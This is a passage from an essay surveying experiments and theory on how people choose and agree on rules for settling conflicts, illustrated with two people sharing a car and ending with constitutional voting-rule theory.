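Engelmann and Grüner take the unselfish proposals as a sign of concern for the group's total payoff. This concern is neither a derived preference, because the person expects to lose by the rule, nor a liking for equal treatment. Someone who has it would propose a different rule if the gains and losses changed, so Ben couldn't count on her to stick to taking turns.

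Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, found much less generosity. Their 150 participants decided in groups of three whether to carry out a project that would benefit some members and harm others. In each round they chose between two of four methods: a majority vote, a coin toss, not doing the project, and a method that combined reports of how much each person valued the project with payments between members. Self-interest was the best predictor of their choices. Once people knew their own stakes, those who would lose from the project tended to choose not doing it over every alternative, while those who would gain preferred a coin toss to no project.

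Both sides preferred voting to tossing a coin, perhaps out of respect for democracy, but a selfish person would prefer voting too. In a group of three, if the other two are equally likely to vote either way, a person gets her way three times in four by voting and half the time by tossing a coin.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because they offered different options. With five thresholds to choose from, a person can be slightly generous while giving up little, by proposing two votes instead of one. With only two methods, someone with a weak concern for others can't compromise this way, and may well choose the one that benefits them more. Ana and Ben's choice between taking turns and going by who has the greater stake is more like the two-method case.

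People behaved differently again when they chose a method before knowing their stakes. Hoffmann and Renes found that people then favoured the more efficient method. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues found in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* that participants adjusted the voting rule to how lopsided the possible gains and losses were. At that stage, the rule that is best for the group on average is also best for each member on average, so these choices aren't evidence of an independent preference.

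### Before a dispute and after it

In their 1988 review of the research on procedures, Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler concluded that people care both about what they get and about how others treat them. It remained unclear when each concern matters more. In *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution*, Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) proposed that people choose a procedure by the outcome they expect, but afterwards judge it by how they were treated, including whether others showed them respect and considered their views.

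They tested this in four studies. In the first, students imagined a dispute and said how likely they were to use each of seven ways of handling it, such as ignoring it, giving in or calling in an arbitrator. They also said how likely they were to get what they wanted, and to be treated with dignity, under each one. Then they recalled a real dispute and said whether they would handle it the same way again. The other studies covered dealings with professors, compensation for injuries and conflicts at work.

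The weights in the table measure how strongly people's answers were associated with the expected or actual outcome and with the quality of treatment. A weight of 0.5 means that when one of these rises by one standard deviation, the answer rises by half a standard deviation, with the other held constant.

| People studied | Outcome, before | Treatment, before | Outcome, after | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
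| 774 students in the US, Hong Kong and Germany | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 346 students in the US and Japan | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Injured Americans (305 before, 223 after) | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| 409 employees in Chicago | 0.51 and 0.64 | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The employees have two weights beforehand because they considered two imaginary dismissals. The pattern is fairly consistent, though some of the comparisons are weak. In the second study, as Tyler and colleagues acknowledge, people imagined everyday disputes but recalled experiences with professors. Among the injured, the difference between the two weights beforehand was not statistically significant, and the two factors together explained only 2 percent of the variation in whether people pursued a claim.

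Mediation, in which a neutral third party helps the two sides reach an agreement, fits the pattern. Tyler and colleagues report that it is hard to get people in a dispute to choose mediation, but those who try it tend to rate it well. They suggest this may justify making it compulsory. Compulsory mediation would be a strange conclusion for the proposal about global preferences to reach, since it would override the preference people state now because they will probably state a different one later.

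Tyler and colleagues also suggest that people who know they care about treatment might still make the self-interested choice because they expect the other side to take advantage of them. Ana might prefer taking turns but ask for the greater-stake rule because she assumes Ben will insist on booking order. If so, telling her what Ben actually thinks before she answers would help.

These findings are less useful for choosing a settlement rule than they first appear, because Ana can hear Ben out politely or be rude to him under any of the four rules. A person may care a great deal about how others treat them in a dispute and have no view about turns, stakes or bookings. The timing still matters for the step in which Ana and Ben name a rule. If they think ahead to Saturday, each will probably think about who gets the car. Asking them which past clashes they thought they had settled well might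 bring out other concerns.

### Whether the question creates the preference

The sceptical view is that people don't have preferences over rules until someone asks, and then make them up from whatever comes to mind. This is known to happen with simpler choices. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people who chose a fairly safe bet over a riskier one with a bigger prize often put a higher price on the riskier bet, which makes it hard to say which bet they preferred.

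Engelmann and Grüner's participants were also generous when proposing a rule and selfish when voting under it. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that choosing a rule makes people think they should do the right thing. A defender of the proposal could welcome this, since asking about rules would then bring out a concern for doing right that asking about outcomes does not. A sceptic could equally say that the question produced the generosity, which was gone by the time participants voted. One could test this by asking Ana again a month later, in different words and with more at stake. If she says "turns" each time, it hardly matters that she first thought of it when asked.

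Her answer might also depend on how someone describes the case. She may say "turns" if they call the trip an outing and "greater need" if they call it a visit to her uncle. In the first study by Tyler and colleagues, it made almost no difference whether the dispute was with a friend or an acquaintance, or about money or an insult. But that analysis pooled all seven ways of handling the dispute. If people liked negotiation more with friends and arbitration less, the two changes could cancel out, so the result is weak evidence about whether the description affects which procedure people prefer.

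People can give inconsistent answers and still have a preference about how conflicts are settled. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) use a formal model to show how questions about single cases can miss a preference about the rule as a whole. Suppose Ana believes in taking turns, and someone asks her whether the car should go to a person who wants it badly or a person who booked it. If she isn't told who had it last, she can't apply her rule. If she has to answer anyway, she may imagine a different history each time, and her answers will look erratic although her view hasn't changed. It would be better to ask her about the rule itself, or to describe several Saturdays together.

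People may also have a preference about rules but none about how to choose between rules. Ana might be sure that she and Ben should take turns, have only a vague idea of what they should do if he prefers booking order, and have no idea how they should settle a disagreement about that. The rule-choice experiments don't test this. Engelmann and Grüner, like Hoffmann and Renes, let the computer pick whose choice of rule would count, and neither pair asked participants whether this was a good way to decide.

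### When one person has no view

Suppose Ben says "turns" and Ana, when asked, has nothing to say. She still wants the car. Ben could take her silence in any of three ways:

- **Consent.** Ana accepts Ben's rule, and it now binds them both.
- **Indifference.** Ana thinks all the rules are equally good, so Ben's preference decides.
- **A gap.** Ana has no preference over rules, so there is nothing yet to combine with Ben's.

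If Ana's silence means either consent or indifference, Ben gets the car this Saturday. The two readings lead to different results a week later if he books first again and says he now prefers booking order. If Ana consented to taking turns, she can hold him to that and take the car. If she is indifferent, she has stated no objection to the new rule, so Ben gets the car again.

| How Ben reads Ana's silence | This Saturday | Next Saturday, if Ben switches to booking order |
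|---|---|---|
| Consent to turns | Ben | Ana |
| Indifference between rules | Ben | Ben |
| A gap | No verdict | No verdict |

Ben's new preference looks derived, but it is the only one available because nobody else has expressed a view. This is a reason to check before treating silence as indifference, especially when one person is more used to arguing about rules than the other.

Reading Ana's silence as consent is safer for her in the second week, but it assumes an agreement she never made. She may have stayed silent because she didn't understand the question or didn't want a quarrel. If we read her silence as a gap, the procedure can't settle the clash, and she and Ben have to talk further or agree on something for this Saturday only, such as a coin toss.

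Ana may also be silent because she is torn. Flanigan and Si distinguish this from indifference with two versions of a runaway trolley. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, most people don't care which. If it will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers, they may be unable to choose because they care so much about both. Ana might be more mildly torn between taking turns, which seems fair, and going by greater need, which would let her visit her uncle. We could check by adding a small advantage to one rule, such as taking turns saving them a phone call every week. That should decide it for her if she is indifferent, but probably won't if she is torn.

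The simplest precaution is to let Ana say whether she doesn't mind, will go along with Ben's rule, or can't decide. A form that offers only a list of rules doesn't let her give any of these answers. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want. If Ana says she'll go along with Ben's rule, Ben should still ask whether she means taking turns or whatever rule he prefers at the time.

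## Whether people's norms for settling conflicts agree

Ana and Ben may each have a firm view about how people should settle clashes over the car and still not know who gets it this Saturday, because they also need to reach the same verdict. People who share a rule usually do, though not always, and people with different rules sometimes do too.

| | Ana's view | Ben's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
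| Same norm, same reading of the facts | Turns, and she had the car last | Turns, and Ana had the car last | Ben gets it |
| Same norm, different readings | Turns, but last Saturday didn't count because the car broke down after a mile | Turns, and last Saturday counted | No shared verdict |
| Different norms, same verdict | Turns | Booking order | Ben gets it |
| Different norms, different verdicts | Greater stake | Turns | No shared verdict |

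If Ana and Ben agree on both the norm and the facts, their conflict is over. This Saturday's conflict is also over if taking turns and going by who booked first both favour Ben. But Ana may hand over the keys thinking that Ben has accepted taking turns, while he thinks she has accepted going by who booked first.

Disagreement about the facts is often easier to resolve than disagreement about the norm. A garage receipt would show whether the car broke down, but not whether a breakdown uses up a turn. If Ana and Ben disagree about that, they have slightly different rules that they both call "turns".

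Some agreement on verdicts also happens by chance. When only two outcomes are possible, two unrelated rules will still favor the same person about half the time. Agreement on verdicts is therefore impressive only to the extent that it exceeds chance.

### Agreeing on the word "fair"

Ana and Ben could both say that they want whatever is fair, but a stranger who knew all the facts about the car couldn't work out from that who should have it. The stranger could apply a rule of taking turns by checking the calendar. A settlement rule has to be roughly that specific, and "fair", "reasonable" and "considerate" aren't until someone says what they require.

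The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis showed in 1979 that people can use the word "fair" for two different rules. They described two people who had done the same job, one for 7 hours and the other for 10. The person who worked 7 hours got $25, and students were asked what would be fair pay for the other. Equal pay would be $25, and an equal hourly wage would be $35.71. Students who imagined that they had worked the 10 hours themselves said $35.24 on average, close to the equal hourly wage. Students who imagined that someone else had worked them said $30.29, about halfway between the two. Both groups were asked about fairness, but more students seem to have thought of equal pay when someone else had worked the extra hours.

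People whose norms conflict might hope to find a middle ground that keeps whatever part of each view the other can accept. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) formally defines such a middle ground and proves that there may be none, or several that contradict one another.

### Evidence that people accept the same ways of deciding

The most direct evidence of agreement comes from a survey about moral and political disputes. For *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States to find out whether people who disagree about moral questions might still agree on a way to settle them, which an AI system could then follow.

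The respondents certainly disagreed about the moral questions. About 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought it unlikely that they would change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years. Hobbhahn and colleagues then asked how far they agreed that a good social policy is one that:

- comes from a representative body, such as an elected government;
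- comes from a team of world-class experts;
- maximises happiness;
- has most people's consent;
- has the agreement of the respondent's friends and family;
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time;
- comes from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree.

Respondents rated each of these in four scenarios. One did not specify a setting. Another described a future society in which everyone is much cleverer than anyone alive today, well educated, and trying to find the best solution. In the third, that society reached a moral view opposite to the respondent's, and in the fourth, it reached the opposite view on abortion.

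Approval was highest for the ideal society. It fell when the result went against the respondent, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, respondents on average approved of six of the seven mechanisms, all except friends and family. This is what we would expect if people have an independent preference over rules, since they approved of a way of deciding after learning that they would lose under it.

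But approving of six mechanisms doesn't select one. An elected government might permit abortion while a panel of experts advised against it, and a respondent who had approved of both wouldn't have said which to follow. Ana and Ben would be in the same position if each told a friend that turns, bookings and a coin toss were all fine. It would help if they really were willing to accept any of the three, but someone would still have to pick one, and both can see which ones favour Ben. When Hobbhahn and colleagues asked respondents for a single favourite, they chose democracy most often, and support for the other mechanisms, apart from friends and family, was spread fairly evenly.

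Some of the mechanisms are also more like the word "fair" than a rule, because people can accept them and still disagree about what they require. For example, two people can agree that policy should maximise happiness but disagree about which policy does.

Respondents may have approved of the mechanisms partly because they expected to win. Most thought each mechanism would lead to results somewhat closer to their own view, and those who expected this more tended to approve more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation can account for less than a quarter of the variation in approval. The scenarios with unwelcome results were meant to rule out this explanation altogether, but people who are sure wiser people would share their view of abortion may struggle to take seriously a scenario where wiser people disagree with them.

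The respondents were not representative of the country, and people tend to agree with the statements that surveys show them. Consulting friends and family is a poor way to make national policy, but it also won net approval in three of the four scenarios, which suggests that this tendency affected the results. Approving a method also had no consequences for respondents, who did not have to live under a law that they thought permitted murder or one that denied them medical care.

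#### What weakened the agreement

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a second survey to test their result. They changed the order of the answers, and asked some people how good the resulting policy would be instead of whether they agreed with a statement. Neither change made much difference, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't come mainly from people's tendency to agree with statements. Reminding people to answer truthfully also made little difference.

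People did approve less when the decision-makers held different political or moral views from theirs, and when the question reminded them that people have flaws. Approval fell sharply when AI systems made the decisions. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people judge a mechanism partly by whether they agree with whoever is running it. A third survey, also published under the title *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, covered what people want AI systems to follow.

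So two people can both endorse "a debate between experts" while picturing different experts. Similarly, Ana's approval of asking a friend to decide probably depends on which friend. Rules that need no decision-maker avoid this difficulty, because Ana and Ben would be using the same calendar and the same coin.

### Adding benefits or multiplying them

People might agree more about what a good settlement looks like than about who should arrive at it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested two formulas for combining what different groups want. The utilitarian sum adds up the benefits. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them, and Moore and colleagues use it to stand for contractualism, the view that a good arrangement is one that everyone concerned could agree to. If *u* is the benefit an option brings a group and *b* is the group's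 share of the population, the two formulas tell us to choose the option with the greatest value of:

- **Utilitarian sum:** *b*₁*u*₁ + *b*₂*u*₂ + *b*₃*u*₃
- **Nash product:** *u*₁^*b*₁ × *u*₂^*b*₂ × *u*₃^*b*₃

If the groups are equally large, the weights don't affect the choice and we can leave them out. In one of the scenarios, three proposals would each lower the cost of a medical visit, in dollars, for three groups of 33 people:

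| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum of benefits, and the third has the largest product. A very small benefit to one group makes the product small, however well the other groups do.

Moore and colleagues asked people which proposal was the best compromise. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, or both. About 100 people took part in each condition. When the formulas disagreed, they chose as follows:

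| Visual aid | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Support for the option selected by the product formula was highest among people who saw the area chart, even though that chart should have nudged them towards the sum. The result without charts is less reliable. When both formulas selected the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers from people without a chart matched it, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Those people may have found the numbers hard to follow.

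The product also did better than two other formulas. One subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, in the spirit of Fehr and Schmidt, and the other uses only the benefit to the group that gains least. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't mean that people were calculating products. Someone who merely refused to leave a group with only a dollar would have chosen the third proposal too. The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards options that gave everyone something, and they were judging as outsiders with nothing at stake.

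#### What the formulas imply for the car

Ana and Ben can't split the car, but they can split the chance of having it. If *p* is again the probability that Ana gets it, the formulas give:

- **Sum:** 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*, which is greatest when *p* = 1.
- **Product:** 10*p* × 6(1 − *p*) = 60*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* = ½.

Maximizing the sum gives the car to Ana, as the greater-stake rule does, and would do so every Saturday with the same stakes. Maximizing the product leads to a coin toss or, over many Saturdays, equal turns. Doubling Ben's stake would double the product for every value of *p* without changing which value is best, so Ana and Ben can use the product without a common scale for their gains. People who share the taste that Moore and colleagues found would therefore probably lean towards turns or a toss, although none of the scenarios involved chance or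 something that only one person could have.

The utilitarian and contractualist formulas also agreed much more often than their philosophical differences would suggest. In randomly generated scenarios with three proposals, they disagreed only about 17 percent of the time, whereas two unrelated rules would disagree about two-thirds of the time. In three existing collections of moral and social judgments, they disagreed between 0.7 and 15 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues call these ballpark figures because they depend heavily on the range of the numbers. Some agreement is also built in, since both formulas favour a proposal that is better for every group.

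### People with different ideals of fairness

Moore and colleagues' participants divided benefits that nobody had earned. Opinions differ more when people have contributed to what they are dividing. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, then worth about $50. Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games with different partners. By chance, some students' investments doubled and others' quadrupled. In each game, both partners then proposed how to divide their combined income, and a random draw picked the game and the proposal that counted.

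How much a student invested was up to them, and the rate of return was luck. Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals that treat the two differently:

- **Strict egalitarianism** divides the total equally.
- **Liberal egalitarianism** divides it in proportion to what each person invested, so that people answer for their choices but not for their luck.
- **Libertarianism** gives each person whatever their own investment produced.

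A student's proposal depended on both what the student thought was fair and how much they wanted the money. Someone who keeps 70 percent may think that 70 percent is fair, or may think half is fair and be somewhat greedy. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated how common each ideal was from how offers changed with investments and rates of return. Their best estimate was 43.5 percent strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians, though each figure could easily be several points off.

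If we picked two of these students at random, the chance that they held the same ideal would be 0.435² + 0.381² + 0.184², or about 37 percent, barely more than the third we would expect if all three ideals were equally common. Agreement was this low even though the students were studying the same subject, in the same year, at the same school.

They would agree on verdicts much more often. The table shows how many kroner each ideal gives the first of two partners, and how often the ideals of two students picked at random would give the same answer.

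| First partner's investment | Second partner's investment | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 200, doubled | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 300 | 400 | 400 | 51% |
| 100, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 300 | 300 | 400 | 70% |
| 100, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 400 | 267 | 400 | 53% |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 500 | 667 | 800 | 37% |

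In the experiment, the partners had the same investment and luck in 44 of the 190 situations, differed only in investment in 50, only in luck in 54, and in both in 42. With this mix of situations, two randomly chosen students would agree on the fair division about two times in three, nearly twice as often as they would agree on the ideal behind it.

Even students who agreed on what was fair didn't always act on it. On average, students offered their partners 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of offers were zero. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of students gave fairness so little weight that their most common choice was to keep everything. Another 35 percent acted mostly on their ideal, and the rest fell in between. Ana and Ben could likewise share an ideal and not follow it, but they can avoid this problem by committing to a rule before either has the keys.

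A later experiment, published in 2020 by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, compared the United States and Norway. Members of the general public in each country decided whether to redistribute money between two workers. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from better work than when it came from luck, but Americans accepted considerably more inequality than Norwegians. An American and a Norwegian might therefore agree about which facts matter and still disagree about how much difference those facts should make.

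### When a person's role changes what looks fair

The Americans and Norwegians had no stake in what they were deciding, but Ana and Ben do. Even if Ana and Ben agree on a norm in the abstract, they may stop agreeing on it once each of them has a side.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both negotiators read the same case materials, guessed what a judge would award, and said what settlement they thought was fair. If they failed to agree, the judge's award applied and both paid legal costs, so each had good reason to settle.

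Some pairs learned their sides before reading the materials, and 72 percent of them settled. Others learned their sides only afterwards, and 94 percent settled. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so selfishness during the negotiation can't explain the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this and related work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that people evaluate information selectively. Someone who reads the materials knowing he is the motorcyclist probably remembers the driver's mistakes better than his own, and so sincerely believes that a large settlement is fair.

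The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original.

These negotiators could have fully agreed on a norm, such as that drivers should pay for the harm their mistakes cause, and still disagreed about what it required. Similarly, Ana and Ben both endorse taking turns but disagree about whether a breakdown counts as Ana's turn. Ana remembers standing beside the road for three hours and thinks it shouldn't count, while Ben remembers that she had the keys and thinks it should.

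More information can make this worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied simulated negotiations in which both sides lost money in a strike until they agreed. The more the negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. Giving them background information about the dispute increased this bias, presumably because each side had more material to choose from. The bias was weaker after they negotiated, so talking may help even when more information doesn't. Looking up the facts may therefore not always reduce Ana and Ben's disagreement. Checking whose turn it was is likely to help, but reading two years of messages about the car is likely to give each of them more grievances.

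Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides compared local salaries with those in similar districts, but they disagreed, in ways that suited them, about which districts were similar. This is weaker evidence of sincere bias than the experiments provide, since a union negotiator has reason to mention well-paid districts whatever she believes.

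Perhaps surprisingly, Cappelen and colleagues found little sign that students chose whichever ideal suited them. When the three ideals implied different splits, a student who always picked the most convenient one could have justified keeping 59 percent of the total on average, instead of half. But students asked for only slightly more in those situations than when all the ideals implied an equal split (73 percent against 71), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If students with high and low rates of return had each favoured the ideal that suited them, one would expect the estimates to fit worse when Cappelen and colleagues looked at the two groups separately, but the fit was not noticeably worse.

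One explanation is that the facts were simple. Each student saw two investments and two rates of return, which left little room for selective reading. The students also had less reason to adopt an ideal that favored them. A negotiator has to persuade the other side, which is easier if she believes what she is saying, but the students were anonymous and could take the money without giving a reason, as many did.

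Fairly simple measures seem to reduce role-based bias. One is to keep people from knowing their roles when they choose a rule or study the facts. Another, which works even when people know their roles, is to have negotiators first write down the weaknesses of their own case. Spamann (2024) reports that this eliminated both the bias and the resulting impasse in later experiments by Babcock and colleagues. Spamann also relays a warning that the results may not carry over to lawyers, because being a party to a dispute is different from representing one. This matters less for Ana and Ben, who are parties. Before arguing about the breakdown, Ana could write that she did have the car for the morning, and Ben could write that she never got where she was going.

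### When different norms give the same verdict

In Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, all three ideals agreed when the partners had invested the same amount at the same rate, because there was no difference between the partners that could justify favouring one of them. Any further difference between two people may matter under one norm but not under another.

Norms conflict mainly when each person has something in their favour, as Ana and Ben also do in the car example. Ana has the greater stake, but Ben booked first and it is his turn. If Ben also had the greater stake, all three rules would favour him, and only someone who insisted on a coin toss would object. If they had equal stakes, had booked at the same moment and had never used the car before, none of the three rules would favour either of them, and a coin toss would be the obvious answer.

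Mixed cases are also the most likely to become disputes. If Ben has the greater need, the earlier booking and the next turn, Ana will probably not ask for the car at all. In 1984, the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein made a similar argument about lawsuits: people tend to settle clear cases out of court, so the ones that reach trial are unusually close. Figures such as the 17 percent disagreement between Moore and colleagues' formulas come from scenarios that weren't chosen for being contentious, so they probably understate how often people's norms diverge in the disputes that need settling. Mixed cases also give each side more facts to interpret selectively.

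Ana and Ben's norms could therefore go most of a year without conflicting, and then conflict on the one Saturday when both people have a good claim. If they chose a rule because it worked well on the easy Saturdays, it would have had little testing on Saturdays like that one.

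## Choosing a rule before knowing which side one will be on

A settlement rule usually outlasts the dispute that prompted it. If Ana and Ben adopt a rule for the car today, it will also settle conflicts on later Saturdays that neither can foresee yet. People who don't know which side they will be on in later conflicts have much the same interest in how those conflicts turn out, so even selfish people may choose the same rule. This is the main theoretical reason to expect more agreement on rules than on outcomes.

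Suppose that every Saturday the car is worth 10 to one of them and 6 to the other, and that each is equally likely to have the greater stake. If they take turns, Ana gets the car half the time, and it is worth 8 to her on average when she does, so the rule is worth 4 a Saturday to her. If the car goes to whoever has the greater stake, she still gets it half the time, but always when it is worth 10 to her, so that rule is worth 5. Ben's figures are the same. Both should choose the greater-stake rule if they can tell whose stake is greater without taking each other's word for it.

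Now suppose they both know that Ana will have the greater stake on nine Saturdays in ten.

| What they can foresee | Rule | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of the greater stake | Greater stake | 5 | 5 |
| Equal chances of the greater stake | Turns | 4 | 4 |
| Ana usually has the greater stake | Greater stake | 9 | 1 |
| Ana usually has the greater stake | Turns | 4.8 | 3.2 |

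Ben now prefers taking turns, and Ana still prefers favoring whoever has the greater stake. They know more about themselves than before, but they are no more selfish. Earlier, they were choosing a rule without knowing which side of later conflicts they would be on, a situation economists call a *veil of uncertainty*.

### Buchanan and Tullock's constitution

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the argument its best-known form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which treats a constitution as something that self-interested people might all agree to. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* asks how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. A person who thinks about this faces two costs:

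- **External costs** come from decisions that the group takes against the person's wishes. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, when nobody can impose anything on anyone.
- **Decision costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and rise steeply near unanimity, because each person can then hold out for better terms.

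The person chooses the number that minimizes the sum of the two costs. That number depends on the subject. Someone who fears losing property will want something close to unanimity, while a smaller number may be enough for clearing mosquito-breeding sites. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a bare majority, and doubt that 51 percent is much better than 49.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that different people would favour about the same number because none of them can predict whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on a given issue. A rule that favours one faction is a poor choice for someone who doesn't know which faction he will belong to. They compare such people to players who discuss the rules of a game before they play. Any initial disagreement among the players is about how the rules would work (the theory component of their preferences), and discussion can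 settle much of that.

To do better with a biased rule, a person would have to foresee some of the issues, know how an even-handed rule would decide them, and have another rule in mind that would serve him better. He would also have to be confident that his gains on those issues would outweigh his losses on all the others. Even then, everyone else would have to accept the biased rule, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the constitution unanimously. They don't argue for this assumption, and say that they are putting aside the question of who chooses the rule for choosing rules.

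People can unanimously choose a rule that doesn't require unanimity. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, explains why someone would consent to a rule that will sometimes override her. She compares what she expects to gain when she is on the deciding side with what she expects to lose when she isn't, so nobody has to judge whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss.

Buchanan and Tullock admit that their argument has little relevance to a society with a sharp and lasting division between classes, races or religions, if one side is clearly stronger when the constitution is written. People who know they will stay on top have no selfish reason to share power. Buchanan and Tullock warn against making too much of this, since coalitions don't last where people can move between groups. But it seriously limits the argument's use for conflicts of wants, because many of the bitterest ones have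 the same two sides every year, and people on one side, such as landlords, rarely expect to end up on the other.

### Rae's three voters

The political scientist Douglas Rae found a simpler way to compare rules, by how often each person gets what they vote for. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), he considered every rule of the form "a change needs at least *k* votes".

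Suppose Dina joins Ana and Ben, and the three will vote on changes to how they run the car, such as lending it to a neighbour or fitting a roof rack. None of them can guess what the proposals will be. Each is equally likely to favour or oppose a given change, whatever the others think.

- **Majority rule.** Ana loses only if both of the others vote against her, which has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼. She gets her way with a probability of 3/4.
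- **Unanimity for change.** If Ana opposes the change, she can block it alone. If she favours it, both of the others must favour it too, which has a chance of ¼. She gets her way with a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8.

A rule that lets any one member make a change also gives her 5/8, because she always gets the changes she wants but can rarely stop the ones she doesn't. The figures are the same for Ben and Dina, so all three prefer majority rule for selfish reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result, known as the Rae-Taylor theorem. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and getting one's way is always worth the same, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected utility.

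This seems to contradict Buchanan and Tullock, who say that people would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. But Buchanan and Tullock let people compensate each other, while Rae's voters can only vote yes or no. Suppose a roof rack is worth 10 each to Ana and Ben, but Dina would lose 4 because the car would no longer fit in her garage. If Ana and Ben pay her 5, she votes for the rack too, so requiring unanimity doesn't block a change that does more good than harm.

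The case for majority rule also depends on how bad it is to suffer an unwanted change compared with missing a wanted one. Under majority rule, Ana has a 1/8 chance of suffering a change she opposed and a 1/8 chance of missing one she wanted. Under unanimity, she never suffers an unwanted change, but she has a 3/8 chance of missing a wanted one. If an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as a missed one, unanimity is better for her. If Ben and Dina feel the same way, all three will choose unanimity, so the veil still leads them to agree, though on a different rule.

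In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) let people's stakes vary from one vote to the next, and let one person's preferences be a clue to another's. If nobody is in a special position beforehand, everyone ranks the rules that treat people equally in the same order, but majority rule isn't always at the top. If there are three voters, and someone outvoted two to one tends to care more than twice as much as each of the other two, all three would do better to toss a coin whenever they disagree. Letting the lone dissenter win would be better still if everyone voted honestly, but it would give people a reason to vote against what they want.

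Rae points out another difficulty, which arises even among people who start out alike. In a group of five under majority rule, each person gets their way 11/16 of the time. If three of them agree to vote among themselves first and then all support whichever side won, each of the three gets their way 12/16 of the time. The other two can no longer affect the result, so they get their way only half the time. All five might choose majority rule before the alliance forms, but afterwards two of them know they are outside it and have good reason to want a different rule.

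### When people can partly foresee their votes

Suppose Ana is wary of change and expects to favour only one proposal in ten, while the other two are still equally likely to vote either way. Majority rule still gives her a 0.75 probability of getting her way. If change needs unanimity, that probability is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.925, so she now prefers unanimity. If she expected to favour nine proposals in ten, majority rule would again give her 0.75, but unanimity would give her only 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325.

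If one group contains both sorts of people, they disagree about the rule. Let Ana favour a change with probability 0.1, Dina 0.5 and Ben 0.9. Their chances of getting their way are:

| Votes needed for a change | Ana (0.1) | Dina (0.5) | Ben (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.145 | 0.545 | 0.945 |
| Two (majority) | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Three (unanimity) | 0.945 | 0.545 | 0.145 |

Nobody has made a proposal yet, and Ana and Ben know only which way they usually lean. That is enough for each to want the rule the other likes least.

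People who know their leanings can still agree on a rule, though. If all three expected to favour nine changes in ten, each could predict her own votes fairly well, but they would still agree on majority rule. It gives each of them a 0.91 chance of getting the outcome she votes for, compared with 0.901 if any one member can make a change and 0.829 under unanimity. Ignorance helps people agree by making their prospects similar, but sometimes their prospects are similar even when they know their leanings.

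### Rules that a group would not vote to change

In *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Salvador Barbera and Matthew Jackson (2000) study which voting rules survive when people's leanings differ. They call a rule that needs *s* votes for a change *self-stable* if fewer than *s* people prefer any one alternative rule to it. A group that used such a rule to vote on replacing it would therefore keep it.

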